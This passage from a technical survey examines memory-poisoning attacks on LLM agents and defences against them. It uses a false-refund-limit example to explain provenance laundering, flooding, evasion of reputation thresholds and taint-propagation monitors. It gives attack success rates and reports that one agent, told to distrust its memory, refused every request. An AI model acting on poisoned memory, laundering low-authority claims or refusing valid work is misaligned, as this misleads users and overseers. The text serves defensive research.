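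Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, because a good enough judge might spot deceptive text however well the attacker wrote it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested this by having language models rate memory entries for maliciousness from 0 to 100 and varying the score at which the system blocked an action. The attacks had been reworked to look harmless. Blocking every attack meant blocking every legitimate action. A threshold that allowed all legitimate actions let 25.9 per cent of the attacks succeed, and one that let only 3.7 per cent succeed allowed just a third of legitimate actions. The test used three models and only 108 episodes, so a better judge might do better. It would still have to separate a false refund limit from a true one when the two sentences differ by a single digit and nothing in the text shows which is right.

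An attacker cannot forge every part of a message. For example, only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid cryptographic signature. The argument therefore applies only to signals that an attacker can produce, wherever they appear, and does not rule out authentication.

Louck formally defines a defence as one that assigns each memory item x a level of authority D(x). The defence is malleable if an attacker can apply some transformation τ that makes D(τ(x)) higher than D(x) without the consent of anyone trusted. Louck built a small model of an agent's memory, with three slots and at most two sessions, and had a program search all its possible states. When authority depended on content, the program found that untrusted text could lead to a consequential action if somebody stored the text and the agent paraphrased it, then acted on the paraphrase. Such a search can prove that this failure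 is possible, but cannot show how often it happens in practice.

A memory can still safely use hedged wording to lower its trust in a claim, because an attacker gains nothing by making a false claim sound doubtful. The upper limit on trust must be set by something other than wording.

### Track records and reputation

A track record is harder to fake than a sentence, because an attacker has to earn it over time. Jøsang and Ismail set out an influential way of scoring one in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), which newer work on agents that trade with each other, such as *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), still cites. The method adds an agent's good actions to a count α and its bad actions to a count β, both of which start at a small positive value. The agent's score is

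α/(α + β),

the mean of a beta distribution, which represents what the record implies about the agent's chance of behaving well next time.

In teams of language-model agents, an agent's past performance can help show how reliable it is. In the tests of *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used earlier interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers more than 90 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. On a harder set, small models did so 40 to 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system that learns a score for each agent over successive rounds and uses the scores to combine the agents' answers, so that it can tolerate agents that deliberately mislead the team.

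*SuperLocalMemory* gives a beta score to each agent that writes to a shared store. Every agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, a score of 0.667, and the software stops an agent from writing or deleting once its score falls below 0.3. In a simulation with ten agents that each performed 200 operations, honest agents ended at about 0.945, while an agent that wrote falsehoods throughout ended at 0.048.

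In another simulation, an agent performed 100 normal operations, which brought its score to 0.902, and then began to write claims that contradicted the store. By the end its score was 0.249, low enough for the software to block it.

The block comes late, however. Going by the published scores, an agent could make about 75 bad writes before its score fell below 0.3, if every bad write counts equally. *SuperLocalMemory* also gives a different formula, in which agents start with full trust and lose up to 0.02 for each contradictory write, and each new signal changes an agent's score less as its history grows. Assuming that scores cannot exceed 1, a new agent could make about 40 contradictory writes under this formula before being blocked, and an agent with 100 earlier good writes could make more than 80. The refund attack needs only one false claim, if the payment agent reads it before anyone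 corrects it.

One partial remedy is to give more weight to recent behaviour, so that months of good behaviour don't protect an agent that has recently changed. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes a Bayesian reputation score that does this. The score would fall faster after the change, but still only after somebody had noticed a false claim.

An honest agent that an attacker has misled is even harder to catch. The ticket-reading agent may earn its good reputation by summarising every ticket correctly, including the one in which a customer falsely gives the limit as 2,000 euros. The memory could score customers instead, but most of them write too rarely to build a record. Under SuperLocalMemory's starting values, a new account would have a score of 0.667, more than twice the level at which the software blocks writing.

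*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* notes that reliability also varies with the task. A source's record of accurate summaries is therefore weak evidence that it is right about refund policy. Even a separate score for each subject would measure reliability, not authority.

Finally, calculating a reputation requires feedback on whether past claims were true. Exam questions have answer keys, but there is often no independent way to check the claims in a memory. The system could count contradictions of the register as bad writes, but that presupposes trust in the register and would penalise an honest agent for reporting an error in it.

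In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report an extreme case of missing feedback in their own working store. After 629 observations, all 37 sources still had a trust score of exactly 0.5 because the software had recorded every observation as neutral. A neutral observation adds half a point to both α and β, which leaves the score at 0.5 but makes later observations change it less. From α = β = 1, one good observation raises the score by 0.167. After 200 neutral observations, it raises the score by only 0.0025. The software had therefore become less responsive to real evidence about its sources without learning anything about them. Bhardwaj and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the software's learning was under proper control.

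In Louck's benchmark, a defence modelled on SuperLocalMemory allowed 68 per cent of disguised attacks to succeed, the same share as no defence. But that version judges whether entries look benign and counts how many agree. It does not use the beta scores, so the result is evidence against trusting content but provides little evidence about reputation.

### The authenticated channel

SAFE-Mem uses the remaining basis, which is the channel by which a claim arrives, such as the finance register's connector, an employee's logged-in session or the public ticket form. The memory's own software records the channel, so a ticket that claims to come from the finance director has only the authority of a ticket.

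The software must have good grounds for the authority label it gives a source. Louck lists several ways to authenticate a trusted tool: both ends of the connection can prove their identity with certificates, the tool can present an access token that works only for the intended service, or it can sign its responses. SuperLocalMemory 4.0 takes a writer's identity from the authenticated session, never from the contents of the request. So far, Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the full check only on the main routes for writing.

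Channel labels can greatly reduce the success of injection attacks. *Forget to Improve* (2026) studied agents that learn from a small memory on the user's own device. About 80 per cent of injection attacks succeeded when the system valued entries by usefulness alone, and none succeeded when it also penalised entries of doubtful origin. The protection weakened when the attacker could forge the origin. All of Louck's guarantees likewise assume that the channel labels are correct.

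The memory must also set a fact's tier by the channel where the agent got it. The figure in the ticket should therefore get the ticket form's tier. If the memory used the ticket-reading agent's login instead, every customer's claims would get that agent's tier. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs every entry, but an agent can validly sign a note that it based on hostile text. The signatures that AWS suggests have the same limitation.

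A genuine message can also mislead if it arrives at the wrong time. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) notes that a check on origin alone does not detect whether somebody has replayed, reordered or omitted user messages. Suppose finance raised the limit to 2,000 euros for a one-week sale. A copy of that message would pass the origin check in March, long after finance had restored the old limit. Within a single session, the paper proposes requiring all messages in their original order.

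Agent memory should give text with no origin label the lowest authority tier. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four memory defences on ordinary conversations, with no attacks, to measure how much they interfered with normal use. One defence blocked any message that did not come from the user. The test data had no field for origin, so the software treated every message as the user's and blocked none. The defence appeared harmless, but the experiment could not show how much such a rule would interfere when messages come from several sources. A deployed memory with the same default would trust all unlabelled text.

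### Capping reliability by channel

Singh combines the channel with the wording in one rule:

r = min(provenance, content),

where provenance is the reliability assigned to the channel and content is the reliability estimated from the wording. Suppose tickets have a provenance value of 0.2 and the finance connector has one of 0.9. The ticket's authoritative wording earns 0.96, but its claim enters the update at 0.2. A hedged note from finance might enter at 0.25, because doubtful wording can still lower trust in a good channel. The rule resembles SAFE-Mem's effective level, which is also the lower of two limits.

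To test the cap, Singh simulated a memory in which four trusted claims had established a true value. An attacker then made up to 50 false claims through a channel with a provenance value of 0.2. Each setting ran 400 times. The table shows how often the false value won:

| Strategy | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of stored claims | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
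| Bayesian update, r from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian update, r capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same trust as the others, the attack success rate returned to 100 per cent. The Bayesian arithmetic was the same in both cases, so the protection came from the channel label.

Singh also compared memory designs in a simple coding assistant that answered questions about one software project. A confident but false web report that the project had moved to a different database always misled the assistant when its memory simply stored and retrieved statements, but never when its memory used capped reliability.

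In these tests, an oracle, a part of the simulation that is always correct, assigned every channel's tier, so the results do not show how well an organisation could assign tiers itself. The data were synthetic, and Singh warns against comparing the success rates with those of published attacks such as MINJA, which work differently. The flood test is still close to the refund case, because it has an established fact, a contradicting source of lower authority and an attacker who can repeat the false value.

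### Why the cap has a threshold

Singh reports that the cap withstands any number of false claims if the attacker's channel has a reliability of 0.5 or less, and fails above about 0.55. The reason for a threshold can be derived from the update rule. Compare the value that a claim asserts with any one of its rivals. The claim multiplies the odds in favour of its own value by

r ÷ [(1 − r)/(k − 1)] = r(k − 1)/(1 − r).

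This factor is greater than 1 only if r(k − 1) > 1 − r, which simplifies to r > 1/k. When r meets this condition, each repetition helps the asserted value a little, and enough of them will overcome any lead. Otherwise, repetition cannot help it.

With two possible values, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose 200 and 2,000 euros start with equal probabilities, and four trusted claims, each with a reliability of 0.9, assert 200. Each claim multiplies the odds of 200 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so together they make the odds 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1. Each false claim of 2,000, with a reliability of 0.6, multiplies the odds of 2,000 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After 21 false claims, their combined factor is about 4,988, and 200 is still more probable. The 22nd raises the factor to about 7,482, and the memory switches to 2,000.

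The same calculation explains the gap between 0.5 and 0.55. Against four trusted claims at 0.9, a flood of 50 false claims can succeed only if each has a reliability of at least about 0.544. At 0.52, 50 claims would fail, but an attacker who kept adding more would eventually succeed. The safe limit for two values is therefore 0.5, even if a test with a fixed number of claims seems to allow slightly more.

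In the flood test, a single false claim always won when r came from the wording. But a claim at 0.96 multiplies the odds by only 24, so three would be needed to overturn odds of 6,561 to 1. If the simulation used two values and equal starting probabilities, the four true claims must have averaged less than about 0.69, presumably because their wording was less firm.

A refund limit can take many more than two values. With ten, the threshold falls to 0.1, so the 0.2 that protected the memory in the flood test is no longer safe. A trusted claim at 0.9 multiplies the odds by 81 and a false one at 0.2 multiplies them by 2.25, so 22 false claims are again enough to overturn four trusted ones. Nous adds a value to its list whenever a claim mentions a new one, so the threshold can fall while the system is running, and an attacker's claims can help lower it.

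Setting r well below 1/k isn't safe either, because the rule as written then counts a claim as evidence against the value it asserts. With two values and r = 0.2, each ticket that correctly gives the limit as 200 euros divides the odds on 200 by four. Seven such tickets would outweigh the four trusted claims and make 2,000 the more probable value. A ticket has no effect on the limit only when r is exactly 1/k, which the memory would have to recalculate whenever k changed. It would be simpler to leave tickets out of the calculation.

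### What the cap costs

The cap holds back true corrections as well as false claims. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a provenance value of 0.3, average accuracy on the contradiction tests fell from 100 to 54 per cent. Accuracy was 88 per cent where conflicts were sparse and 21 per cent where there were many false statements. The same thing happened with the coding assistant. Given a legitimate correction from a low-trust source, the capped memory kept the wrong answer, while the ordinary memory changed to the right one. Some of this loss may come from the update rule itself, because with two or three possible values, a true claim at 0.3 counts as evidence against the value it states.

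Converting text into subjects and values also loses some information. In a test on 30 facts from a real software project, 100 per cent of questions could be answered from the memory with perfect extraction, compared with 97 per cent with the actual extractor. Singh regards this loss as a minimum because the test displayed every stored belief, including misfiled ones that an ordinary search might miss.

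The protection also disappears if a claim loses its original label. When Singh passed the false claims through a trusted tool and let them take on the tool's tier, attack success rose from 0 to 100 per cent. It returned to 0 when the simulation gave the claims the tier of their original source. Nous has no mechanism for tracing claims to their original source, and Singh considers such tracing a harder problem than the Bayesian update.

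## How a low-authority claim comes to look authoritative

The false claims in Singh's work prevailed once they carried a trusted tool's tier. This is an example of laundering, in which a low-authority claim loses the record of its origin, and the memory or its readers then treat it as more authoritative than its source. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that the claim's content may not change at all. Later readers can no longer tell whether it came from a web page, a model's inference or an authorised policy.

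### Three ways to lose the origin

Louck identifies three forms of laundering, and in the refund case a single ticket can start all of them.

A summary can drop a claim's source. The ticket-reading agent correctly records that a customer gave the limit as 2,000 euros. The support-lead agent then condenses its notes into a handover document with the line "Refund limit: 2,000 euros". The line now comes from a middle-tier writer and doesn't mention the ticket. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports similar drift in five-stage chains of agents, where claims changed meaning and gained unsupported details. Storing the source and the evidence separately from the claim's text reduced both problems.

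A low-authority claim can look authoritative when a trusted tool repeats it. Suppose finance keeps disputed tickets in its own case system. An agent that looks up a case gets the customer's sentence back through finance's authenticated connector. If the memory assigns authority tiers by channel, it puts the sentence in the top tier, where it can replace the older January entry. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a tool's authentication as evidence of who sent a reply, not of where its contents came from.

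Several weak entries can also seem to confirm each other. The ticket-reading agent's note, the support lead's handover and the case record all put the amount at 2,000 euros. They look like three independent sources, but all three come from one ticket.

Checking the writer's tier on each direct write would stop the ticket-reading agent from replacing the register's entry, but it would not catch any of this. The support lead is allowed to write handovers, as finance's connector is to return case records, and no rule prevents entries from agreeing. Each write is legitimate on its own. The problem is where the writer got the value, which the check does not examine.

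### Claims that gain authority without an attacker

In most memory systems, a model rewrites conversations as short, lasting entries instead of storing them word for word. Researchers call this step consolidation. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether consolidation alone can raise a claim's authority. They call it "authority collapse" when an entry keeps a claim but drops the source details that limited its use, and "authority laundering" when someone deliberately exploits this fault.

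Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, contains 350 pairs of conversations. Zhan and colleagues built them from 50 customer-service histories and seven kinds of unjustified upgrade, such as treating a third party's report as a fact about the user, or an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, for example that the user's home city is Asterhaven. In one, the user says so. In the other, the claim appears only in a source that cannot authorise the later action, such as a tool result quoting a third party. After consolidation, a judge model sorts each unauthorised claim into one of three outcomes:

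- omitted, if no entry contains the claim;
- preserved, if every entry that contains it also keeps the limiting source;
- upgraded, if any entry presents it as an established fact, preference, decision or rule.

Zhan and colleagues combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. Five of the sets adapt the instructions of existing memory products to a common format, so their results apply to the adapted instructions and not to the products as shipped.

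| Memory-writing instructions | Unauthorised claims upgraded, mean of seven models (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 classic | 7.6 | 0.0–21.4 |
| LangMem | 16.0 | 3.7–29.7 |
| Mem0-inspired (written for the study) | 16.4 | 4.6–35.1 |
| Mem0 additive | 17.1 | 3.4–26.0 |
| Minimal (written for the study) | 21.6 | 6.9–37.7 |
| Letta | 22.0 | 4.9–44.3 |
| Graphiti | 24.0 | 6.6–41.7 |

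Some claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, Mem0 classic with GPT-5.5, stored none of the unauthorised claims. Omission also lowers the average upgrade rate. Overall, the systems omitted 74.0 per cent of the unauthorised claims, preserved 8.2 per cent and upgraded 17.8 per cent, so about two-thirds of the claims they stored had gained authority. When Zhan and colleagues changed the minimal instructions to require models to store the claim, the upgrade rate rose from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent. It fell to 9.9 per cent when they also told the models to record who made the claim, how uncertain it was and any endorsement.

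These upgrades lead to wrong actions. When entries omitted their sources, models took the action in 50.3 per cent of unauthorised cases and 49.4 per cent of authorised ones. The rates were close, as expected, because the entries were identical in both cases. Naming the source in the entry's text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5 per cent. A separate authority label reduced them to 5.8 per cent, while authorised actions rose to 53.9 per cent.

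Zhan and colleagues also tested labels that software assigned. A model picked the message that best supported each entry, and a fixed rule turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, and successful authorised actions stayed at about 40 per cent. The conversations came from ordinary customer service, so the test did not measure how well the model picks messages when someone is trying to mislead it.

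Xu and colleagues report much higher rates in attack scenarios. On cases derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, 95.8 to 100 per cent of the consolidated memories presented hostile outside content as the user's own history or as an approved procedure. The models that wrote these memories were older, had at most 14 billion parameters, and were given instructions that did not cover how far to trust each source, so the AuthMem-Bench figures are a better guide to current systems.

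### How memory products remove doubt

Consolidation can also make a claim sound more certain. Kwon found that agents obey firmly worded notes whatever source the notes cite, and traced the firm wording to the step that writes memory. Kwon gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual, tentative remark about Alice's promotion to administrator, phrased in five ways. Both products stored all five versions as flat, dated statements, whereas a store that kept the original words never did. When mem0 was run with four different models, each removed the doubt from at least four of the five versions, so the problem is not specific to one model.

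This failure can also happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but lost that status in a session that the memory never received. The agent then wrongly granted 69 per cent of requests with mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same conversation, both products updated the entry and the agent granted none. Each figure is based on only 16 requests. The refund desk would have the same problem if a support lead said during a sale that the limit was probably 2,000 euros that week, and the memory kept only "the refund limit is 2,000 euros".

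Kwon tried several remedies. Tagging mem0's entries as "unverified" reduced wrongful grants from 72 per cent of requests to between 28 and 52 per cent, depending on the model. Telling the agent to distrust its memory stopped wrongful grants, but the agent then declined to decide any request, even when its memory was correct. Telling the memory writer to keep the speaker's doubt worked better. Wrongful grants after hedged remarks fell from 45 to 10 per cent, and the agent still acted on firm, genuine statements. With an authoritative staff directory, the agent made the right decision every time on the three models tested.

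Preserving expressions of doubt does not stop an attacker who states a false claim as fact, and some of these expressions have little effect. On four of five models, a note that Alice was "reportedly" an administrator led to as many wrongful grants as a flat statement. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon tested separately, granted only 5 per cent of requests on hearsay. The directory also protects against false claims stated as fact, but only if it is correct, as it always was in the test.

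### When the model gets the blame

Laundering also hides the cause of a failure. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a team of three agents that shared one store and wrote reports from it. One uploaded document, styled as company policy, led them to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agent cited the document as its authority in its reasoning. An organisation that looks only at the agents' behaviour may conclude that the model is at fault and retrain it, while the document stays in the store. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap.

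Three existing methods for finding the cause of agent failures gave different results on the same 64 failures, all of which the planted document had caused. One method attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third returned "memory_ambiguous" for all 64. The abstract's statement that the attribution system attributed all 64 failures to the model is therefore true of only one method.

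Ahad and colleagues also argue that auditing only the model's behaviour cannot separate the two causes, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same records. Auditing the memory makes it possible to distinguish them. When they removed entries one at a time and reran the agents, they identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

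Labels help only if they last as long as the memory. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), kept its labels only for a session, and in Ahad and colleagues' tests it lost them in 101 of 110 cases. Storing each outside document with a label that made the software strip certain instructions from the document blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. But Ahad and colleagues concede that a summary can include an outside document's content and still be stored with an internal label.

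### TMA-NM: authority that follows the origin

Louck's own defence, TMA-NM, addresses this weakness with taint propagation, the rule that anything derived from a low-authority source keeps that low authority. A monitor outside the model enforces the rule in four parts.

The monitor fixes each entry's origin when the entry enters memory, based on the channel it came through, not its content. Only entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. Entries from untrusted outside sources can never justify such an action, and neither can an agent's own notes, though the notes can inform its answers.

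Anything derived from an entry inherits the least trusted origin among its sources. The support lead's handover therefore remains untrusted even if its wording is neutral. The monitor cannot follow data inside a tool, so it gives the tool's output the least trusted origin among the call's inputs. It treats the output as trusted only if all the inputs are trusted and the tool is on an approved list. In the refund case, an agent can look up a dispute with a trusted case number and get back a customer's words, which the monitor would treat as trusted if finance's case system were on the list. The retailer would have to keep that system off the list.

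A claim can gain authority, which Louck calls elevation, in only two ways. First, at least two independent trusted principals, such as an internal registry and a bank, can vouch for the value. They must have separate cryptographic identities and administrators, and must not draw on the same upstream data. Second, the user can authorise the specific action with a single-use token that covers the tool, value, amount and time. Repeating 2,000 euros in any number of tickets would not raise the claim's authority.

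The monitor also keeps a log of writes, elevations and decisions. Each record includes a code computed from the previous one, so later tampering is detectable. The log helps investigators but does not block attacks.

Louck states three theorems about a single security condition: no item of untrusted origin may authorise a consequential action without elevation.

1. Any defence that decides by content, or by a link to a source that depends on content, can be laundered into breaking the condition.
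2. If the monitor does not fix the origin at writing, an attack can break the condition.
3. A defence that binds authority to origin, and allows only the two forms of elevation, always satisfies the condition.

The theorems hold for Louck's three-slot model of memory, with a threshold of two principals. For the third theorem, a program checked all 3,270 reachable states. Louck also used the program to check that no single step can break the security condition, and argued by hand that the number of slots and sessions does not matter. The third theorem is not very surprising, because the modelled gate permits an action only when the security condition already holds for the item behind it. The search adds assurance that paraphrasing and later sessions do not let an action bypass the gate.

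In Louck's benchmark, eight models, mostly from 2025, faced direct attacks and all three forms of laundering. Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had corroborated. They differed on the attacks, and on whether they would act on legitimate but uncorroborated outside information without asking the user:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded (%) | Laundered attacks that succeeded (%) | Acted on uncorroborated outside information (%) |
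|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Lineage (recorded links to sources) | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TMA-NM blocked all 192 attempts of each type, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. It also blocked all 96 attacks on a real memory product, Mem0, where half the attacks succeeded without a defence. The lineage defence failed when a summary broke the link to the source, because it treated entries with no link as trusted. A stricter version that rejected such entries stopped attacks through summaries, but 74 per cent of attacks through trusted tools still succeeded.

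The comparison is less conclusive about information-flow control. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *PerMIT* that Louck's version treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so its failure is weak evidence about systems that label their memory.

TMA-NM's usefulness also depends heavily on the test. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, it failed to retain most of what users asked it to remember, whereas the legitimate actions in Louck's table already had corroboration. Task success in Louck's tests depended on that corroboration. Without elevation, TMA-NM still stopped every attack, but task success fell from 96 to 77 per cent.

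These guarantees still depend on authenticated channels, but requiring two principals limits the damage when one is compromised. In Louck's tests, attackers who controlled one principal never succeeded, but those who controlled two independent ones succeeded in 67 per cent of trials. TMA-NM does not protect answers, so an agent could still tell a customer that the limit is 2,000 euros.

TMA-NM may also miss a false refund limit, because it checks the values in a tool call, and a refund call contains a payee and an amount but not the limit. Suppose the order system and the bank both confirm that the customer paid 1,500 euros. The amount could pass the check even though the agent approved the refund because of the false limit in the ticket. To prevent this, the payment tool would have to require the limit as an input or look it up in the finance register.

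### What carries over to shared memory

Louck excludes attacks across agents through shared memory and suggests extending TMA-NM across agents as a next step. The origin labels and the log should carry over easily to shared memory if the store assigns the labels itself and no agent can bypass it when writing.

Inheritance is harder because agents also communicate outside the store. If the ticket-reading agent messages the false limit to the support lead, who then writes it to the store, the store has no link between the new entry and the ticket. The messaging system would have to pass along the ticket's label. Otherwise, the store could treat anything an agent writes as no more trusted than the least trusted material read by that agent or by any agent that informed it.

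The lack of protection for answers also matters more in a team of agents. An agent working alone gives its answer to a person, who may question it, but an agent in a team may pass its answer to another agent. If the answer loses its label on the way, the second agent could use it to justify a payment.

Elevation needs new definitions for shared memory. Customers are users of the refund desk, but their approval must not authorise a change to the refund limit. Two agents that have read the same ticket do not count as independent principals, so the store would need to record what each agent relied on. The theorems would also need a new proof, since they concern one agent's memory.

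PerMIT hides untrusted text from the main agent until a person or a checking model confirms the exact value for a particular tool. Once enough distinct users have confirmed a shared entry, others can use it without confirming it themselves. Jiang and colleagues have computer-checked proofs only for the single-user part, and they acknowledge that honest reviewers can confirm a false claim.

### ClawMMU: treating the model as an untrusted source

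*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter inheritance rule. Every piece of memory has a label that gives its owner, origins, authority and where agents may use it. Derived memory gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and agents may use it only where they may use all of those inputs. The rule applies Biba's low-water mark to stored text, but also counts the model itself as an input of the lowest authority, because hostile text can influence what the model writes.

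Everything a model writes, even an accurate summary of the finance register, therefore stays at the lowest level, called Evidence, until the memory's owner approves it, either directly or in advance. Agents may read Evidence but not act on it.

ClawMMU also deals with sources that turn out to be bad after other entries have drawn on them. Each page of memory has a counter that rises by one when the owner revokes the page, and derived memory records the counters of all its sources. If finance discovers the fraudulent ticket and has it revoked, the ticket's counter goes from 0 to 1. The support lead's handover recorded a 0, so the system will no longer trust the handover when an agent next retrieves it, and finance does not have to find every copy. Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design, and they list where to place authority in multi-agent systems as an open problem.

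### The cost of taint propagation

Under these rules, authority falls automatically but rises only through a deliberate decision, so labels tend to move down. Suppose one in ten entries is untrusted, and an agent reads ten entries at random before writing a note. If the note inherits the lowest authority among them, it has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of being trusted. A note that draws on ten such notes, each with different sources, has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or less than 3 in 100,000.

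Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this effect, known as label creep, without language models. Their labels marked secrecy instead of low integrity, but they spread in the same way. Once an agent received marked information, its later work carried the mark. When 4 of the 20 tool calls in a task introduced a mark, routing messages through a central coordinator increased the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between agents. Giving the tools that introduced marks to a few dedicated agents reduced that share, though no team structure stopped the spread entirely. The benefit of dedicated agents favours having one agent read all the retailer's tickets.

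Finer labels can reduce the cost. One baseline that Zhan and colleagues tested gave every memory the lowest authority found anywhere in the conversation. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1 per cent, but so did authorised ones. Labels for individual claims stopped nearly as many unauthorised actions and allowed 53.9 per cent of authorised ones. Xu and colleagues likewise limit each claim q to the lowest authority among the sources that support it:

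authority(q) ≤ min authority(o), over all sources o that support q.

A memory that contains both a customer's request and finance's limit can then treat them differently. However, it is hard to determine which sources support which claim. FIDES, in its basic form, avoids this problem by tainting a model's output with the labels of everything in its context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes an alternative that passes on a label only when the labelled text influenced the output. This greatly reduces unnecessary tainting but no longer guarantees that every influence is tracked, and an attacker needs only one untracked influence. Xu and colleagues compromise by using the least trusted candidate source whenever it is unclear which one supports the claim.

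Some facts will still need more authority than they inherit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The retailer can reduce the need for endorsement by copying the refund limit from the finance register into memory without a model rewriting it. Under TMA-NM, that entry would keep the register's authority. Under ClawMMU, it would start as Evidence like any other tool output, but finance could approve entries from the register in advance if it owned that part of the memory.

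## Independent confirmation, repetition and admission to memory

When an entry inherits the tier of its source, independent sources can raise that tier by confirming the entry. Louck's version of this rule requires two trusted principals that draw on different data. A looser rule might admit a claim once enough agents have made it. That is safe only if their agreement is evidence for the claim, and in a shared memory it often isn't, because agents read each other's entries and write them back in other words.

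### Agreement and evidence

Two reports are independent if, for a given state of the facts, the content of one does not change the chance that the other will say the same. Suppose a report that the refund limit is 2,000 euros is 1.5 times as likely if the limit really is 2,000 as if it is not. One such report multiplies the odds of 2,000 by 1.5. The factors of independent reports multiply, so ten of them change the odds by a factor of

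1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

Suppose one agent summarises a ticket and nine others copy its note. The nine would repeat the note whether it was true or false, so each copy has a factor of 1, and the ten notes together have a factor of only 1.5. If the odds were 20 to 1 against 2,000 being correct at the start, ten independent reports would make them about 3 to 1 in favour, while the original note and its nine copies would only bring them to about 13 to 1 against.

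Many real cases lie in between. Suppose there are two possible values, and each of the nine agents copies the first note half the time and otherwise checks for itself, with a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each agent then repeats 2,000 with a probability of 0.8 if that value is true and 0.7 if it is false, so each repetition multiplies the odds that it is true by about 1.14. All ten reports together multiply the odds by about 5, as much as four independent reports would.

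Entries under different names may still not be independent. Ten customers may have read the same false post, or one customer may have opened ten accounts. Two agents that run the same model may misread a blurred scan in the same way. Conversely, one agent can pass on information from two independent sources, such as a finance memo and a bank record. A memory system therefore has to count independent sources rather than writers.

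Agreement among independent sources does not give them authority either. If ten customers separately saw a 2,000-euro limit on a sign in the shop, somebody should ask finance about it, but finance still sets the limit. Independent confirmation is most useful for facts that nobody sets, such as whether a courier's depot is closed.

### Copy detection in data integration

Database researchers met this problem when combining data from many websites. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava studied how to find the true value when some sources copy others. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes their method, DEPEN, as the first Bayesian truth-finding model to account for copying.

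A shared mistake is the main clue that one source copied another. As *Data Fusion* (2015) explains, accurate sources can agree on many true values without copying, but independent sources rarely give the same false one. Suppose two sources are each right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of nine equally likely wrong values. If they are independent, they agree on the true value 81 per cent of the time and on the same wrong value about 0.11 per cent of the time. If one always copies the other, they agree on the true value 90 per cent of the time and on a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. One shared true value therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.1, while one shared mistake multiplies them by 90.

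DEPEN needs an estimate of the truth to recognise a mistake, so it starts with the majority value. It then estimates which sources copy, gives suspected copiers less weight, and estimates the true values again. It repeats these steps so that the estimates of copying and of the true values improve each other.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes is a poor way to detect copying from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. Several sources may also copy one original, or copy through an intermediary. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) describes how a source can also depend on another by deliberately contradicting it, which cancels its vote. A copier may have checked some of the values it provides, so discarding all of them would be wrong.

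This method would find little evidence of copying in the refund attack, because the ticket-reading agent and the support lead may agree on hundreds of true facts and share a single mistake. If several agents have already repeated that mistake, DEPEN's first majority vote may even select it as the true value. But an agent memory, unlike the web, can record which entries an agent read before writing a new one, which reduces the need to infer copying from the values.

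### CAMA: counting sources instead of entries

*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to retrieved memories. Its system, CAMA, groups entries by the evidence behind them before weighing the competing values.

In the published tests, CAMA retrieves ten entries for a query. A trained network then distributes each entry across six slots, each representing one underlying piece of evidence. The weight zᵢⱼ is the share of entry i assigned to slot j, and each entry's weights sum to 1. Recorded links between entries influence the grouping but do not determine it, because two entries from the same source may be separate evidence for one question and duplicates for another.

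The presence of a slot, eⱼ, is the largest weight that any entry gives it, so further copies do not increase it. CAMA divides each eⱼ by the sum of all of them to get a share pⱼ. With the setting that Lin and colleagues used, the effective number of sources is

N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆²).

Suppose the payment agent retrieves the register's entry and nine notes from one ticket, and the network groups them perfectly. Two slots then each have a presence of 1 and a share of 0.5, so N = 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, although there are ten entries.

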